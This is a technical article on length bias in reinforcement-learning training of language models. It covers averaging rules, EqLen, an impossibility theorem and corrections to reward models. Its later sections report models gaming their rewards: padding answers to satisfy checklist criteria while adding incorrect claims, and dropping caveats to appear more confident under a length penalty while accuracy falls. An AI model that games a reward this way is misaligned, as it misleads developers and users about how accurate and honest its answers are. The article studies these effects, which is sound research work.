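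GSPO, like GRPO, gives each response equal total weight. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that equal weighting does fairly little harm in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses generally balance, but that it matters more in GSPO. GSPO clips whole responses, which removes a much larger share of tokens than GRPO's clipping does. If it removes more wrong responses than correct ones, for example, the update comes mainly from correct ones, and less remains to offset the preference for short correct answers.

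The paper's remedy, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length. This cancels the division by length, so on fresh data a token has the same weight in a short response as in a long one, as in Dr. GRPO. In a comparison by EqLen's developers, LUSPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 78.8 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for GSPO.

LUSPO's multiplication does not remove another effect of length. The exact importance weight of a response is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens, and GSPO takes the $L$-th root of that product for a response of $L$ tokens. Suppose the current policy is on average about 1 percent more likely than the old one to write each token. The exact weight is then about 2.7 for a 100-token response and 22,000 for a 1,000-token one, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. *VESPO* (2026) objects that a moderately outdated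 short response and a severely outdated long one can receive identical weights.

*VESPO* replaces the exact weight $W$ with $W^{c_1} e^{c_2(1-W)}$, which suppresses extreme values. The formula does not include the response's length, but its effect can still depend on length. If both constants were 1, the short response in the example would have a weight of about 0.49 and the long one practically zero. *ReSPO* (2026) also uses one formula for every length, and acknowledges that this kind of reshaping accepts some bias to reduce variance. In an asynchronous run, where long responses tend to be the most outdated, such formulas could give almost no weight to the long responses that the system had waited for.

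### EqLen: comparing only equal lengths

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no averaging rule can fix length bias while the trainer compares responses of different lengths. Suppose a correct response has 50 tokens and a wrong one has 500. Dividing each response's loss by its length gives each token in the short response ten times the weight of a token in the long one. Without the division, the long response has more total weight.

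Their method, EqLen, changes how the system generates responses:

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt in parallel.
2. When one ends, the system cuts a segment of the same length from the other, and the two form a pair.
3. The unfinished text becomes the opening of two new continuations, which form the next pair.
4. The trainer updates only on the new text in each pair, and skips pairs with equal rewards.

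An unfinished segment has no answer, so its reward is the highest reward among its continuations. If a response starts well and then goes wrong, training does not have to penalise the good opening.

The team gave each method the same number of GPU hours and ran it with five seeds. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for the 32-billion-parameter model.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
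|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.9 | 51.5 | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 75.8 | 54.6 | 61.2 |
| GSPO | 76.6 | 55.4 | 61.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 77.4 | 56.1 | 62.5 |
| DAPO | 78.2 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| LUSPO | 78.8 | 58.2 | 63.4 |
| EqLen | 84.2 | 64.0 | 68.5 |

Comparing segments of equal length explains only part of EqLen's lead. When the system collected just one pair of equal-length segments per prompt, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 77.5 percent, about the same as Dr. GRPO's. The full method extracts about six such pairs for each pair of responses it generates. In 48 GPU hours, it produced 51,456 samples that affected the update, compared with 8,520 for GRPO. Much of the gain seems to come from the additional comparisons and from credit for partial reasoning.

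The reward rule may also introduce a length preference. A finished segment's reward depends on one answer, while an unfinished segment receives the highest reward among at least two continuations. If each continuation is right half the time, at least one of two independent continuations is right 75 percent of the time, which would favour continuing over stopping. Averaging the rewards instead would remove this advantage, but it lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 to 80.6 percent.

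### The impossibility theorem

*On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards* (July 2026), by six of EqLen's eight authors, returns to the dilemma. An outcome reward, such as a check of the final answer, scores only the finished response. According to *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (Schwab, 2026), the impossibility paper examines whether a correct gradient is compatible with length neutrality for different classes of policy. The result depends on explicit assumptions about what the policies can represent, called realizability assumptions.

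A simplified case shows where the conflict comes from. Leave out the baseline, and let the trainer multiply the summed token gradient of each response by a weight $w(L)$ that depends on its length. The expected update is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[w(L)\,R]$$

The correct update direction is the gradient of expected reward, $\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]$. If the policy can change the probability of each length separately, an update that weights each token in a response of length $L$ by $w(L)$ has this direction for every possible reward only when $w(L)$ is the same at all lengths. But if neutrality means giving every response the same total weight across its tokens, $w(L)$ must be proportional to $1/L$. Both conditions can hold only if all responses are equally long.

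The argument fails even in this small case because it assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of each length separately. With only two possible lengths, making one more likely always makes the other less likely.

Where its assumptions hold, the theorem shows that no general rule can be both unbiased and length-neutral for outcome rewards. Schwab notes that a biased update can still point toward higher reward, so a biased rule will not necessarily make a model worse.

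Schwab gives an example in which dividing the loss by response length lowers the overall success rate. Suppose a policy fails 10 percent of the time, gives a short correct response 10 percent of the time, and gives a long correct response 80 percent of the time. The short response takes 1 step and the other two outcomes take 100. Dividing by length reinforces the short correct response so strongly that the long correct response becomes less likely. Both the short correct response and the failure gain probability, so the policy succeeds less often.

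In this example, the reversal happens only if the other responses are more than about 33 times as long as the short one. Schwab then checked 1,176 versions of the policy with different probabilities. None reversed at a length ratio of 10, which is the ratio between the 100-token and 1,000-token responses used earlier. Three reversed at a ratio of 20, and 156 reversed at a ratio of 100.

A run can recover from a reversed update. Schwab simulated a small decision process and repeated each run with 32 seeds. Average reward started at 0.855. After 512 responses, it had fallen by 0.004 with division by length and risen by 0.021 without it. After 8,192 responses, the runs with division had overtaken the others, at 0.971 against 0.955. Schwab built the process to produce the initial decline, so the simulation gives little evidence of how often such declines occur in language models.

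### A batch already skewed toward short responses

None of these studies both changed the averaging rule and selected responses by completion time, so we have to infer the joint effect of the two. In the earlier two-length example, half the responses are long, and long responses are right 80 percent of the time and short ones 40 percent. Here we assume that short responses have 100 tokens and long ones 1,000. The table shows the push toward long responses per response launched, scaled so that a short response always has a weight of 1.

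| Averaging and baseline | Every response kept | One long response in five kept |
|---|---|---|
| Constant divisor, mean of kept responses | +0.10 | +0.033 |
| Divided by length, mean of kept responses | +0.055 | +0.018 |
| Constant divisor, no baseline | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| Divided by length, no baseline | −0.08 | −0.096 |

When the baseline is the mean of the kept responses, selection reduces the push by two thirds under either rule, and dividing by length does not reverse it. Without a baseline, dividing by length makes training favour short responses even if the system keeps every response. This affects developers who train a model to imitate only its correct responses and average the loss within each response first.

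Dividing by length also makes a faulty baseline more harmful. If the trainer counts the missing long responses as zeros in the baseline, the push is −0.027 with division by length, compared with −0.004 with a constant divisor.

No averaging rule corrects for the missing responses, because the weights depend on length rather than on the chance of being kept. Inverse-probability weighting would make each long response that was kept count five times as much as a short one. GRPO's division by length makes it count a tenth as much, which is one fiftieth of the weight required to correct the bias.

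When DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, it also gives each token more weight in batches with fewer tokens. The first batch of an asynchronous run might contain only 100-token responses, while a balanced batch with the same number of responses averages 550 tokens per response. Each token in the first batch would then count 5.5 times as much. Unless the optimizer rescaled the updates, they would be unusually large for the batches most skewed toward short responses. Dividing by a constant instead of the batch's token count avoids this.

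Some methods use the mean reward of a whole batch as the baseline. Schwab shows that if responses are independent, subtracting this mean only shrinks the expected update slightly, but warns against applying this result to batches selected by completion time without checking how the selection works.

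## The opposite pull in human-feedback training: reward models that favour long answers

Collecting the responses that finish first leaves the trainer with too few long ones. In training from human feedback, reward models often give higher scores to the longer responses among those collected, so the policy learns to write longer responses.

### How a reward model learns to favour length

To learn from people's comparisons, a reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability:

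$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's scores until they predict people's choices. The data doesn't include reasons for these choices, so any property that preferred answers tend to share can raise an answer's score.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model on conversations with pairs of answers. People had preferred the longer answer in 58 percent of the pairs. The model chose the preferred answer in 80.7 percent of the pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 56.9 percent of the pairs where it was the shorter one.

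A slight preference for longer answers in the data can become a strong one in the policy. If longer answers won 58 percent of comparisons and a reward model could use only length, it would fit the data best by scoring the longer answer 0.323 higher. Training from human feedback usually subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a typical penalty strength of 0.04, the policy that best balances reward against this penalty would multiply the starting model's odds of giving the longer answer by $e^{0.323/0.04}$, or about 3,200. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves toward it.

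Imbalanced data only partly explains why reward models favour long answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward even though, according to the paper, the training data contained no explicit preference for length. The best correction it tested lowered the correlation only to 0.468.

Rewards based on checklists can also favour long answers. In the checklists that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined, about 90 percent of the reward weight was on criteria that an answer meets by containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. During training, the share of these criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while its answers became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The analysis is correlational, but adding material is an obvious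 way to meet such criteria.

### A reward based only on length

In 2023, many researchers treated growing response length as a side effect of PPO, then a common training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the apparent improvement from training came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers to technical questions (Stack), and artificially generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

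First, they compared rewards before and after training among outputs of similar length. Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an output came to a target length. The win rates below show how often simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's output to the starting model's.

| Setting | Longer answer preferred in data | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length-only reward |
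|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement in win rate. Any preference the judges had for long answers cannot fully explain this. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of comparisons, while the longest of eight outputs from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48 percent. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned much besides length, though these results don't show that the judges cared only about length.

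Singhal and colleagues also tried several remedies, and none worked in every setting. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where outputs shrank to 148 tokens and judges preferred them to standard PPO outputs 57 percent of the time. On WebGPT, balancing reduced the reward model's accuracy to 52.6 percent, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward hardly changed, falling from 0.67 to 0.62.

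The researchers found a likely reason by tracking the reward models' predictions during training. Confidence stayed low on most pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A reward model may rely on length because length is easier to learn than quality, even from balanced data.

Subtracting a length penalty from the reward did worse. In two of the three settings, training no longer raised the reward at all.

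### Multiplying the reward instead of subtracting a penalty

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, argue that subtraction itself is the problem, because it lets a model earn reward by being brief even when its answer is bad. Their method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$\hat{R}_i = \frac{R_i}{1 + \alpha\,L_i/\bar{L}}$$

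Here $L_i$ is the response's length, $\bar{L}$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The table compares this formula, with $\alpha = 0.33$, to subtracting $0.33\,L_i/\bar{L}$.

| Response | Length | Reward after subtraction | Reward after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Half the average | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correct | Twice the average | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | Half the average | −0.17 | 0 |
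| Wrong | Twice the average | −0.66 | 0 |

If every response in a group is wrong, subtracting a length penalty still gives the shortest one a positive advantage, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. With rescaling, all the rewards are zero and the group has no effect. When Li and colleagues tried subtraction at several strengths, length and performance both fell each time, and length fell quickly. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a model that generates queries eventually stopped reasoning under continued pressure from a subtracted penalty.

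For rewards of 0 or 1, rescaling is equivalent to penalising length only in correct answers, which other methods already did. Scores from a reward model have no natural cutoff between right and wrong answers. When the researchers penalised length only in responses that scored above a chosen cutoff, every cutoff they tried gave lower rewards than ordinary GRPO and made responses too short. Rescaling needs no cutoff, because the amount a response loses for its length is proportional to its reward.

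The method requires rewards that are never negative. If a wrong answer scored −1, as in DAPO, rescaling would give a long wrong answer −0.60 and a short one −0.86, favouring the long one. For chat training, Li and colleagues therefore convert each score to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the score of a reference answer.

The chosen $\alpha$ is the largest for which a response with the group's highest reward and average length would almost always keep a non-negative advantage. This gave 0.33 for maths but only 0.00133 for chat, where doubling the length from the average lowers the reward by about 0.13 percent. This small penalty can still matter because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences when most answers score about the same.

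In the chat experiments, the team trained two Qwen3 models with a current reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Both benchmarks use another model as judge, but only the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto: score | Arena-Hard-Auto: tokens | AlpacaEval: score | AlpacaEval: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
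| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, while rescaling left it almost unchanged. The score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 with rescaling, but ordinary GRPO also reached 90.6, so most of the gain came from training with the reward model. The main benefit of rescaling was that it avoided the extra length.

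The smaller model's results are the clearest evidence that some of the extra length was worthless. Ordinary GRPO raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19 points but lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval score by 6.

### Whether length corrections last

Some newer reward models instead favour short answers in certain tasks. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models grade-school maths problems, each with a wrong solution and two correct ones. The wrong solution and one correct solution averaged under 200 words, while the other correct solution was a padded version of about 480. A reward model with no length bias would choose each correct solution over the wrong one equally often.

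All five reward models had a significant length bias. The oldest favoured padded solutions. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, but these models penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer.

Fein and colleagues list the Skywork model used in the chat experiments among those that overcorrect. But its scores rose with length on a broader benchmark, with a correlation of 0.267, and training against it with GRPO doubled the length of chat answers. A reward model can therefore penalise padding in maths and still favour longer answers in conversation.

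Corrections applied after training the reward model can also fail, but the one in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) improved benchmark scores by 3.11 points on average across 33 reward models. It estimates the effect of length from the average reward of answers of similar length, then subtracts it.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues retested the method in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) by having each of five reward models choose the best of several answers to a prompt. With all prompts pooled, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four newer models ended up favouring shorter ones, and three had a stronger length bias than before. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so the second measurement matters more for training.

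Correcting for length bias can also lead the trained model to exploit another flaw in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. They tested two penalty strengths and ran each setting with four seeds. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the stronger penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Stronger penalty |
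|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at their levels from before training, which indicates that the penalty caused the changes in both.

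The researchers call this bias substitution. Reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, so a model trained to be brief can drop its caveats, which uses fewer tokens and also raises its score. This explains the increase in confidence better than the loss of accuracy, which might also come from having less room to recall or check a fact. The researchers did not test rescaling the reward by multiplying it, and Li and colleagues did not report confidence, so it is unknown whether rescaling avoids the problem.

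Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere, because the trained policy may write answers unlike those in the set. They recommend training a policy against the corrected reward and measuring its accuracy, the length of its answers, its confidence and its tendency to agree with users. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to establish success by this standard.

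### When people want the longer answer

A preference for length is sometimes justified. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be long, and that some prompts ask for detail. They leave open whether an ideal reward should be uncorrelated with length. Forcing the correlation to zero could therefore teach a model to leave out explanations that people value.

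*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to each prompt for this reason. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) instead creates pairs of answers designed to separate content from wordiness, so that a reward model can learn to reward useful detail but not padding. Both approaches are more defensible than a uniform penalty, but they depend on correctly judging how much detail a prompt needs.

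The same objection applies to the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Some of the reward gain they attribute to length may have come from the additional information in longer answers.

### When two length biases cancel out

If the reward favours long answers and the collection rule drops them, average length can stay the same even though both biases distort learning. This is an inference from how the two biases work, and none of the studies above tested it directly.

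The earlier two-prompt example shows how this could happen. Short answers are right more often on the easy prompt, while long answers are right more often on the hard one, and the system keeps every easy group but only one hard group in five. Suppose the reward also includes an undeserved 0.1 for every long answer. The table shows the push toward long responses per launched group, with each group's mean reward as the baseline.

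| Biases present | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.025 |
| Collection only | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.015 |
| Reward only | −0.025 | +0.125 | +0.05 |
| Both | −0.025 | +0.025 | 0 |

With both biases present, a model that can learn only one general tendency toward length would keep its answers the same length, although it should learn to write longer ones. A model that can learn separate habits for easy and hard questions would shorten its answers to easy questions half as fast as it should and lengthen its answers to hard questions a quarter as fast as it should.

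Fixing only one bias could make the results look worse. If the developer fixed only the collection rule, training would push toward longer answers twice as strongly as it should, and the developer might blame the fix for the longer answers. Fixing only the reward would make the model write shorter answers when it should write longer ones.

In the closest experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced outputs above a length threshold with others from the same batch, while the reward model still favoured length. On WebGPT, average length rose from 100 to only 127 tokens, compared with 230 under standard PPO. Average length alone would not have shown that the reward model was as biased as before. In the other two settings, training no longer raised the reward. The researchers selected outputs by length rather than completion time, and did not test whether the bias towards short outputs and the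 reward model's bias towards long ones caused separate harms.

Collecting only the responses that finish first can also change the rescaling penalty, because the penalty depends on the group's average length. Suppose a group has three responses of 400 tokens, three of 600 and two of 2,500, all correct. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the 400-token responses earn 0.049 more than the 600-token ones. If the system drops the two longest before computing the average, the gap grows to 0.075. Dropping long responses therefore makes the penalty on the remaining ones harsher, unless the trainer uses an average that includes the dropped responses.

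*What Broke & Why* describes a warning sign of a push toward long answers: median length keeps rising while accuracy levels off, so each correct answer takes more tokens. This sign may not appear when a collection bias holds length down, so developers can test the two biases separately. They can test the reward by scoring short and padded versions of the same answer, as Fein and colleagues did. They can check collection with the records described earlier, such as the lengths of the responses launched and of those kept.
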